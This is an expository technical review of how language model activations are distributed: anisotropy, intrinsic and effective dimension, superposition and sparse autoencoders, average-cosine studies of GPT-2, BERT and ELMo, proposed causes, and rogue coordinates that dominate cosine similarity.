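# Low intrinsic dimensionality and anisotropy of language model activations

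## Activation vectors, superposition and the ways to measure dimension

A language model represents each piece of a text as a vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in a large model, and updates that vector many times before predicting the next word. Since 2019, researchers have measured how these vectors spread through their space. The vectors tend to point in similar directions, a property called *anisotropy*, and a few very large entries dominate them. By some estimates, they also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have entries, which is called *low intrinsic dimensionality*. Research on interpreting the vectors starts from the superposition hypothesis, which seems to conflict with these findings. It holds that the vectors represent more separate properties of the text than they have entries, each along its own direction.

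Whether the two pictures conflict depends on what researchers measured. "Dimension" and "anisotropy" each refer to several different quantities, and for one simple set of vectors, different measures of dimension give values from 4 to 999.

### How a transformer builds an activation

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block mixes in information from other positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position separately. Each block computes an update, which the model adds to the vector the block received. After any layer, a token's vector therefore equals its starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far, as described in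 the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). This running sum is the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector for one token at one point in the network, either in the residual stream or at the output of a single block, and its entries are its *coordinates*. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model, has 4,096 coordinates. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses this model for most of its measurements.

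Each block adds to the activation, so activations usually grow longer with depth. In GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), the overall average activation grows from a length of 35 to 379 across the layers, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). Most models since GPT-2 therefore normalise a copy of the activation as input to each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates from every coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, only divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Before a learned rescaling of each coordinate, both methods give a vector with d coordinates a length of √d, which is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. The blocks therefore respond to an activation's direction and hardly at all to its length. But the division doesn't help separate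 the things stored in the vector, because it multiplies signal and background by the same factor, as Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors x and y, it is x·y / (|x||y|), the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Whether a cosine is large depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.22 in 20 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore ordinary in 20 dimensions but about 13 standard deviations from the mean in 4,096.

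### The superposition hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis its standard form. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, that the model is thought to represent along a direction. If feature i has direction aᵢ and is present with strength zᵢ, the activation is the weighted sum

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

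*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this as x = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the directions and at most K of the M strengths in z are nonzero. Superposition means that there are more features than dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features must overlap.

Because feature directions overlap, reading one feature can also pick up part of the others. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of the activation with aᵢ. If the directions have length 1, the result is zᵢ plus a term zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ) for every other active feature j. These extra terms are called *interference*. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength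 1, each reads as 1.31. When only one of them is active, it reads correctly as 1, but its inactive neighbour reads as 0.31, which a simple threshold can set to zero.

Sparsity makes the interference between features tolerable. Few features apply to any one token, so most of the interference terms are zero most of the time. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training small networks on lists of artificial features, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each network had to compress its list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with errors on important features weighted more heavily. Without a nonlinearity at the output, such a network can at best keep the principal components, the directions of greatest variance. With a ReLU at the output (a function that sets negative numbers to zero), the result depended on sparsity.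 When five features were compressed into two dimensions and were always active, the network represented the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

These networks show only that superposition can arise from ordinary training. The same paper calls it "very unclear" what carries over to real models. Assuming sparsity also restricts what can count as a feature. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a library, where "this book is in English" is a sparse feature if most books are in other languages, but "the language of this book" is not, since every book has one.

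### Why there is room for so many directions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If the cosine between two directions can be anywhere between −μ and μ, for some small tolerance μ, instead of exactly 0, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves this using random vectors. Each of a vector's d coordinates is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen independently and with equal probability. Every such vector has length 1, and the cosine between two of them is the average of d independent terms, each +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the probability that the cosine exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are m(m−1)/2 pairs among m vectors, so the probability that any pair exceeds the tolerance is less than m²·exp(−dμ²/2).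 If m is smaller than exp(dμ²/4), this probability is less than 1, so there must be a set of m vectors in which every pair is within the tolerance.

With 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimension squares that number, to almost 800 million. With 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.2, it guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷. With 20 dimensions and the same tolerance, it guarantees only one, which is trivial. The number grows exponentially with dimension because each direction excludes only two caps of the sphere, one around itself and one on the opposite side, and the share of the surface they cover shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises.

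Many directions are useful only if interference stays small when several features are active together. With k active features, the total interference can reach kμ in the worst case. Keeping it under an error ε for every possible combination requires each overlap to be at most ε/k, which takes a dimension of order k²·log m. Garg and colleagues show that no arrangement of directions allows a much smaller dimension if the readout is linear. But overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel, and Vompa finds that for any given combination of features, a dimension of order k·log m is enough with high probability. Without noise, the condition is d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ), where δ is the chance of failure. For a million features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 features to be active at once at full strength. The bound is conservative, but the number of features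 active at once must still be far smaller than the total.

None of this establishes that language models represent more features than they have coordinates. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. The observation that first suggested it was that a single coordinate can respond to several unrelated concepts, but they note that this can also happen when there are fewer features than coordinates.

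The main tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength fᵢ(x) for each unit, or *latent*, and a ReLU sets most of these strengths to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each latent's learned direction by its strength, then adding the results to a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes the network to use few latents per token. After training, researchers work out what each latent stands for from the texts that activate it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were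 active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many of the latents had clear meanings, which is encouraging for the hypothesis. But Wang and colleagues rightly say that this is not a direct test, because a method that can only return a sparse code will return one for any data.

### Measures of direction and dimension

The most common measure of anisotropy is the *average cosine*, which is the mean cosine between many randomly drawn pairs of activations. It is 0 when directions are evenly spread and near 1 when they lie in a narrow cone. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports values of 0.86 to 0.99 across 21 models at the layers where languages share most. The average cosine is usually high because all activations share an offset. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code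 Language Models* (2026) measures this offset directly by dividing the length of the average activation by the average length of an activation. If all activations are about equally long, the average cosine is roughly the square of this ratio.

*Centring* means subtracting the average activation before measuring. It removes the offset, but it also makes the average cosine uninformative. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that K centred vectors of equal length have a mean pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(K−1), however they are arranged, and this is close to zero when K is large. A value near zero after centring is therefore a result of the subtraction and is not evidence that the activations are evenly spread.

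The next measures all use the *spectrum*, which is the list of eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, from largest to smallest, of the activations' covariance matrix, or of their second-moment matrix if they are not centred. Each eigenvalue is the variance (or the mean square) along one of a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components. The singular values of the table of activations are the square roots of these eigenvalues, apart from a constant factor.

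The *participation ratio* is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². If K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals K. If they are unequal, the largest ones dominate because of the squares. IsoScore\*, which scores evenness of spread from 0 to 1, equals (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1), so it contains the same information. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out that IsoScore\* therefore measures how much anisotropy there is but not which directions it lies in. Two sets of activations with the same eigenvalues get the same score even if the corresponding directions are quite different.

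*Effective rank* divides the spectrum by its sum to get proportions pᵢ, then takes the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ). It too equals K for K equal values. There are two versions, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses. Roy and Vetterli, who introduced the measure in 2007, used singular values, as do Wang and colleagues. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance, which are the squared singular values. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) mentions both options. Squaring exaggerates the differences between large and small values, so the squared version never gives the higher number. On the same eigenvalues, the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows.

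A cruder measure is the *number of components for 90% of variance*, which is how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach 90% of the sum of all eigenvalues. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, defines effective dimension this way. The 90% threshold is a convention. Sample size also limits all of these spectral measures, because N centred activations span at most N − 1 dimensions, so 100 activations can't give a dimension above 99 in any model. *Intention Collapse* (2026) states this limit for its own measurements.

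*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent ways in which the data vary locally, even if they lie on a curved surface that bends through many dimensions. Estimators usually use the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. Intrinsic dimension can be far lower than the measures based on the spectrum. For example, as t runs around a circle, the points with the thousand coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, and so on up to cos 500t, sin 500t form a closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. Yet all thousand coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio and both effective ranks are 1,000. The measures also disagree on real activations, though less sharply. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) examines a speech recognition model in which, between layer 15 and the last layer, the effective rank on clean speech fell from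 186 to 137 and the participation ratio from 57 to 37, while the nearest-neighbour estimate rose from 9.0 to 12.3.

### One set of vectors under every measure

Suppose that activations have 1,000 coordinates. One coordinate always equals 30, and the other 999 are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so the vectors have 999 degrees of freedom. With an unlimited sample, the measures have the following values.

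| Measure | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.47 | about 0 |
| Participation ratio | 4.4 | 999 |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 76 | 999 |
| Effective rank, plain singular values | 932 | 999 |
| Components for 90% | 811 | 900 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 999 | 999 |

A vector's squared length is about 30² + 999 = 1,899. The dot product of two vectors is about 900, because only the constant coordinate contributes systematically, so their cosine similarity is about 0.47. The uncentred spectrum has one eigenvalue of 900 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, which gives a participation ratio of 1,899² / (900² + 999), or 4.4. In the squared version of effective rank, the large eigenvalue is 47% of the total, and the exponential of the entropy is 76. The plain version uses the singular values, which are 30 and 999 ones. The largest is then under 3% of the total, and the effective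 rank is 932. Ninety percent of 1,899 is 1,709, and reaching it requires the constant coordinate and 810 others. Centring removes the constant and leaves 999 equal eigenvalues. The intrinsic dimension is 999 with or without centring, since shifting all the points doesn't change the distances between them, but an estimator working from a realistic sample would give a much lower figure.

The offset in this example is not extreme. The random part of each vector has a length of about 32, slightly more than the offset itself. In GPT-2, *Attention Mean Fields* finds that the averages for individual token types lie at a distance from the overall average of about 0.8 times the offset in early and middle layers, and of 0.3 times at the last. (Single activations scatter more widely than averages do, so the comparison is rough.)

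Anisotropy can refer to a high average cosine or to uneven variance, and a small change to the example separates the two. If the large coordinate varies with mean 0 and variance 900 instead of staying at 30, it is positive in some vectors and negative in others, and the average cosine drops to about 0. The participation ratio is still 4.4, but centring no longer raises it. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) makes the general point that shifting the mean changes the average cosine but not measures of variance computed from the covariance. So neither a high nor a low average cosine shows whether the variance is uneven.

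### Which finding would leave no room

If all activations lay in a flat subspace of few dimensions, say 20, there could not be many nearly orthogonal features. A feature's direction is the change in the activation when the feature switches on, and the difference between two points in a flat subspace runs along that subspace, so every feature direction would have to fit into the same 20 dimensions. Suppose a table has a row for each feature's reader and a column for each feature, and every reader gives 1 for its own feature. The table's rank is then at most 20. In any table of rank r with n ones on the diagonal, the squares of all the entries add up to at least n²/r. For 1,000 features in 20 dimensions, the off-diagonal entries must therefore have a typical size of at least 0.22, which is about what random directions give. Choosing the readers separately from the feature directions does not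 lower this limit. With ten features active, interference would be about 0.7 against a signal of 1. Garg and colleagues use a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon that gives a similar limit for the largest entry. Superposition would still be possible, as the pentagon shows in two dimensions, but only with large overlaps and hardly more than one feature active at a time.

A low-dimensional subspace limits the room for features only if it contains the activations almost exactly, to within the precision at which later layers can read them. Containing most of the variance is not enough. If one coordinate had a variance of 99,900 and 999 others had a variance of 1, a single direction would hold 99% of the variance, but the activations could still vary in 999 other dimensions. A low participation ratio or effective rank therefore leaves room for features, unless the small eigenvalues are so small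 that rounding or noise obscures the variation they measure. A full spectrum doesn't prove that features exist either, because the 999 low-variance coordinates in this example contain only random numbers.

A high average cosine is also compatible with superposition. A constant offset uses up one direction, and a later layer can subtract it. Superposition can work even when the feature directions themselves are nearly parallel. Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal directions and add the same long vector to each, so that every pair has a cosine of, for example, 0.9. The features remain readable because the vector used to read a feature must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the feature's own direction need not be.

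Some estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models are near twenty. The argument about subspaces would apply if those twenty dimensions were flat, but it does not apply to a curved surface. The closed curve in 1,000 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, yet 1,001 equally spaced points on it have pairwise cosines of exactly −0.001. A one-dimensional curve can therefore pass through a thousand nearly orthogonal directions, but an activation on it cannot vary along two of them independently. A low intrinsic dimension, if the estimate is sound, limits how many features can vary independently around a given activation, but not the total number of features.

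## Average cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo

### The shared direction in static word vectors

Before transformers, language software usually gave each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it. Some of these static vectors already pointed in similar directions. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words on Wikipedia text with the skip-gram method. They took the dot product of the average vector with the vector of each of 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands. Every product was large and positive. Vectors from GloVe, a similar method, had no such common direction, and its vectors for rare words pointed away from the average.

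Skip-gram's training rule accounts for the difference. The method learns two vectors for each word, a word vector and a context vector. For every pair of neighbours in the text it also draws S random words as negative examples, and it changes the word vector in proportion to

(1 − σ)c − σ₁c₁ − … − σ_S c_S.

Here c is the real neighbour's context vector, c₁ to c_S are those of the random words, and each σ is the model's current probability that the pair is real. At the start every σ is near 0.5, so the pushes away from random words outweigh the pull towards the real neighbour by S to 1. Word vectors and context vectors therefore separate into two groups that point in nearly opposite directions, and the σ of random pairs falls until the pushes and the pull balance. For the word "tuesday", with five negative examples, the average weight settled at 0.693 for real neighbours and 0.138 for random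 ones, a ratio of about five. When Mimno and Thompson raised S from 1 to 15, the average dot product with the mean vector grew, and ten random starts for each value gave indistinguishable results. So this shared direction comes from the training objective and has little to do with what the words mean.

Subtracting the mean made little difference. The correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2018) subtracted the mean and then removed each vector's components along the few largest principal components, which mostly encode word frequency. This clearly improved results on several tasks.

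### Ethayarajh's experiment

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations*, made the corresponding measurement on models that compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word. The models were GPT-2, BERT (a 2018 Google transformer that reads a sentence in both directions at once) and ELMo (a 2018 recurrent network with no attention blocks). GPT-2 and the version of BERT used here have 12 layers each and ELMo has two, not counting the input layer, which Ethayarajh included as layer 0. The sentences came from the SemEval sentence-similarity tests of 2012 to 2016, where the same words recur in different contexts. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five contexts.

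For each layer ℓ, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences uniformly at random and estimated

Baseline(ℓ) = E[cos(f_ℓ(x), f_ℓ(y))],

where f_ℓ(x) is the activation for occurrence x and E is the average over random pairs. This is the average cosine. It was close to 0 only in ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters and ignores context. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also tended towards higher values in higher layers, although BERT's second-to-last layer exceeded its last. Ethayarajh concluded that the activations of all words lie in a narrow cone, and that this is inherent to representing words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

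Ethayarajh used the baseline to correct other measures, including self-similarity, the average cosine between occurrences of the same word. If random pairs average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's occurrences resemble each other less than random words do, so Ethayarajh subtracted the baseline. The corrected self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, and words like "the" and "of" had some of the lowest values. GPT-2's last layer appeared almost maximally sensitive to context.

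That last result is largely due to the subtraction. The corrected value can't exceed 1 minus the baseline, so it has to be small when the baseline is almost 1. For example, if the baseline is 0.99 and a word's self-similarity is 0.995, the difference is only 0.005, but without the shared offset the word's occurrences would have an average cosine of about 0.5.

A similar problem affects the paper's best-known figure, that a single fixed vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's activations after correction. Ethayarajh measured this by the share of the first principal component, which before correction was around 30% in most GPT-2 layers and below 5% in BERT and ELMo. Without centring, an average cosine of 0.6 would put about 60% of the sum of squares in the shared direction alone, so the numbers almost certainly come from centred data, although the published formula includes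 no centring. If so, the calculation removed each word's average activation, the obvious candidate for a fixed vector, before testing how much a fixed vector could explain.

Later measurements support the average cosines themselves. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (Bihani and Rayz, 2021) applied the same measure to 1,000 random words in BERT, GPT-2 and two other 12-layer transformers, XLNet and ELECTRA. GPT-2 and XLNet had far higher values than BERT and ELECTRA, which Bihani and Rayz attribute to GPT-2 and XLNet learning from context in one direction at a time. ELECTRA's low average did not reveal that its activations formed dense clumps far apart from each other.

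### A narrow cone or a common drift

The average cosine reflects only the offset that activations share, not how they spread around it. If GPT-2's middle-layer activations all had length 1, an average cosine of 0.6 would mean that their average has length 0.77, the square root of 0.6. A typical activation would then be about 39 degrees from the average, and subtracting the average would leave a remainder of length 0.63. Because GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, this remainder could point in any direction within the 767 dimensions perpendicular to the average, much as in the 1,000-coordinate example above. Even with an average cosine of 0.99, the remainder would have a tenth of the activation's length. Determining whether the remainders spread over many dimensions requires the spectrum.

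Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, reject the cone interpretation for a similar reason. They studied the embedding table, which holds one learned vector per token, and argue that the vectors drift in a common direction during training and that a simple transformation restores an even spread.

Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found that activations form separate clusters. Within each cluster, the activations are evenly spread once the cluster's mean is subtracted, which they call local isotropy. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, take this as a sign that transformers already use the capacity of their space. The evidence for local isotropy is weaker where it rests on cosines, because subtracting the mean in itself brings the average cosine close to zero. The existence of the clusters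 does not depend on that subtraction. Because each cluster has its own offset, describing the whole model with a single offset is a simplification.

Principal components test the drift reading better, because the usual calculation subtracts the mean first. Bihani and Rayz found that the ten largest accounted for only 17 to 24% of the variance in BERT, which is consistent with a common offset and a fairly wide spread around it. In GPT-2 they accounted for as much as 97%, most of it on the first component in layers 3 to 8. So GPT-2 has uneven variance as well as an offset, and much of the unevenness comes from a few huge coordinates and the extreme activation of the first token.

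### Proposed causes

**The softmax loss.** Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, locate the cause in how models learn to predict words. The model compares its last activation h with an output vector w_j for every token j in the vocabulary. It gives token j the probability p_j = exp(h·w_j) / Σᵢ exp(h·wᵢ), a formula called the softmax. The loss is −log p_y, where y is the token that actually comes next. With a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent makes two kinds of change:

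- the correct token's vector w_y moves by +η(1 − p_y)h, towards the activation;
- every other vector w_j moves by −ηp_j h, away from it.

This resembles skip-gram, with the entire vocabulary as negative examples. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every update pushes its vector away from the current activation. If the activations share an offset, these pushes add up and move all the rare tokens in the opposite direction. For a token that never occurs in the training text, the loss keeps falling however far its vector grows along any direction that has a negative dot product with every activation. The process also encourages an offset in the activations. Once most of the vocabulary lies on one side, giving every activation a component in the opposite direction lowers the probability of all rare tokens at once.

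Many models use the same table for input and output vectors, a practice called weight tying. In those models, the drift also affects the vectors that enter the first layer.

The argument doesn't fully explain why the whole table should drift. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the changes to all the output vectors in one step of plain gradient descent add up to zero. The table's average therefore doesn't change, and the movement of a few frequent tokens balances that of the many rare ones. Weight tying can upset this balance and move the average. So can Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales each parameter's step according to the size of that parameter's recent gradients.

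Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found anisotropy in models that build their word vectors from characters and in transformers for other kinds of data. These models have no separate vector for each rare word, which suggests that rare tokens are not the whole explanation. They point to the attention block instead. This block computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, then applies a softmax to the dot products of the query with the keys to get weights. To put most of the weight on a few tokens, the block needs large differences between these dot products. Godey and colleagues found that queries and keys both drift along a shared direction during training, which makes their dot products large in absolute value.

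The drift helps sharpen attention when keys differ in how far they extend along the shared direction, because a long common component in the queries multiplies those differences. An identical shift in all the keys would not sharpen attention, because adding the same number to every dot product leaves the softmax unchanged. This is a plausible reason for queries and keys to have an offset, but it is less clear that the activations they are computed from need one too. Godey and colleagues report that activations can be anisotropic without drifting.

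Attention can't be the only cause, because ELMo has no attention and its activations also share a direction. The effect is more extreme in Mamba-130M, a small language model that replaces attention with a running state that it updates at every token. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, compared its final states for different sentences and found an average cosine similarity above 0.999. The states for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

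*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* proposes a mechanism by which word frequency could lead to anisotropy during training. It assumes that, around a token's usual position, its vectors lie close to a curved surface of few dimensions. A small displacement of size t along the surface then departs from the flat tangent plane by only about t². The gradient for a layer's weights is a sum of products between an error signal and these displacements, so weights that act on directions along the surface receive updates about 1/t times larger than weights that act on directions perpendicular to it. The layer then responds more strongly to the directions along the surface, and the next gradient is again larger along them. The effect should be strongest for frequent tokens, whose vectors stay closest to their usual position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the paper finds a correlation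 of about −0.5 between a token's log frequency and how far its input vector moves around its own average late in training. The correlations are only −0.2 and +0.1 in the two EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in masked words.

For each of ten models, the main experiment finds the principal components of early activations around chosen tokens and compares the size of the gradient along them with its size along an equal number of perpendicular directions. Early in training, the gradient is often ten or more times as large along the principal components, and the gap usually narrows later. Much of this may follow from the design, because the gradient is a sum of products with the activations and would be larger along high-variance directions even if the error signals were random. The experiment also subtracts the mean activation first, so it is relevant to uneven variance but can't explain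 a shared offset. The paper also suggests that grammar favours a few dominant directions, but its main experiment doesn't test that.

### Models with little or no shared direction

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the larger Pythia models are isotropic, although they have softmax outputs and self-attention like other transformer language models. Pythia is a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. From these snapshots, Machina and Mercer conclude that anisotropy in other models doesn't develop in the way earlier theories predicted. In the large Pythia models, training tunes the final layer normalisation so that its output is evenly spread.

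This shows that a transformer language model need not be anisotropic at its output. Its earlier layers could still be anisotropic, because layer normalisation ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor and adding a learned constant, which can shrink or cancel an offset that is still present in the residual stream.

More recent measurements also depend on where in the model they are made. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared the input embedding tables of six open models from 2024 and 2025:

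| Model | Average cosine | Length of mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, leaving aside SmolLM2, based on the length of the mean vector. That length doesn't by itself measure anisotropy, because multiplying a whole table by 100 makes its mean 100 times longer without changing any angles between its vectors. GPT-OSS-120B has an unremarkable average cosine. SmolLM2, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 use weight tying, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 don't and have the lowest average cosines. That fits the softmax explanation, though the untied models are also much larger.

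All but one of these tables are close to isotropic, whereas the 2026 comparison of 21 multilingual models found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 in activations at selected layers. Although these measurements come from different studies, together they suggest that the offset in recent models arises mostly inside the network. Ethayarajh's results also suggest this, since almost all hidden layers had a higher average cosine similarity than the input layer.

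Averaging token vectors over a sentence raises the cosine similarity further. If single tokens share an offset that gives them an average cosine of 0.6, and their remaining parts are independent, averages over 20 tokens have a cosine of about 0.97, because averaging shrinks the independent parts and keeps the offset. Wagh and Singh report 0.98 for such averages in RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT. For Mamba, they report 0.997 on pairs from a sentence-similarity test but only 0.45 on ten unrelated sentences. Related sentences should score higher, but probably not by this much, so Mamba's value for averaged outputs remains uncertain.

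### Attempts to make activations more isotropic

If an uneven spread wastes capacity, models should improve when training evens it out. Ding and colleagues tested three ways of doing this while adapting existing models to particular tasks. The first penalises cosines between the output vectors. The second, spectrum control, pushes the singular values of the output table to decline more slowly. The third trains an extra network to map the activations to an even, bell-shaped distribution. On nine language-understanding tasks with BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, almost every result was similar to the unmodified model's or worse, and only two were significantly better.

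The translation results are more informative because Ding and colleagues also measured isotropy there. The cosine penalty didn't change isotropy, so its failure to improve translation doesn't show whether isotropy helps. Spectrum control raised the isotropy score from 0.88 to the maximum of 1.00, but the English-to-Romanian BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.2 to 22.9. The German-to-English score fell from 22.8 to 16.3. This shows that forcing an existing model to be isotropic can harm it, though a model trained that way from the start might adapt.

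In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) controlled the spread of the activations themselves, using IsoScore\* instead of the average cosine, which they consider a flawed measure of isotropy. Performance improved on most tasks when they made the activations *less* isotropic. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue that isotropy is incompatible with clusters and therefore works against linear classification, which gives a reason to expect this result. With two tight clusters, most of the variance lies along the line between their centres, and with K clusters it lies in at most K − 1 dimensions. Spreading the variance evenly would make the clusters harder for a classifier to separate.

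Correcting the vectors after training often helps when the task compares them by cosine. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, tested ways of combining and post-processing BERT's activations on eight sentence-similarity tasks, six clustering tasks and twelve classification tasks. Their methods improved similarity and clustering. In such tasks, a large offset pushes every cosine towards 1 and hides the differences that matter. A trained classifier can learn to ignore a moderate offset but may fail when the offset is extreme. Wagh and Singh trained a small classifier on Mamba's final states to recognise grammatical sentences, and it gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. The layer normalisation they placed before the classifier did not remove the offset, because it subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates,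 not the average over sentences.

Measures of the spectrum aren't a reliable guide to quality either. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that effective rank depends strongly on training settings. Larger batches consistently raised it but didn't reliably improve performance. Weakening weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) substantially lowered it and had inconsistent effects on performance.

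## A few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity

Average cosine similarity can be high because all coordinates contribute a little or because a few contribute a lot. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to three coordinates contributed most of it in four transformers, and called these coordinates *rogue dimensions*. Other papers call them outlier dimensions, though definitions vary. Researchers still disagree about whether these coordinates matter to the model or only distort measurements of it.

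### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine is too:

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (|x||y|).

Coordinate i's contribution is the average of the i-th term in the cosine similarity sum over many random pairs. These contributions add up to the average cosine. If all coordinates in a 768-coordinate model contributed equally, each would account for 0.13% of the average cosine.

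Timkey and van Schijndel computed these shares for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, in versions with 768 coordinates and 12 layers. They ran the models on 85,000 tokens from random Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128, and drew 500,000 pairs of activations. They included two sets of static vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe, for comparison. The last column of the table comes from a second test, explained below.

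| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of the top coordinate | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.22 | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
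| GloVe | 0.10 | 10.5% | 98.7% |

In BERT, one coordinate accounted for at least two thirds of the average cosine in every layer from the second onwards, even where that average was low. XLNet had no such coordinate in its first three layers, but from layer 6 on, one coordinate accounted for over 90%. GPT-2 depended less on a single coordinate until its last layer. In layer 11, its top three coordinates contributed almost equally and together accounted for 81%.

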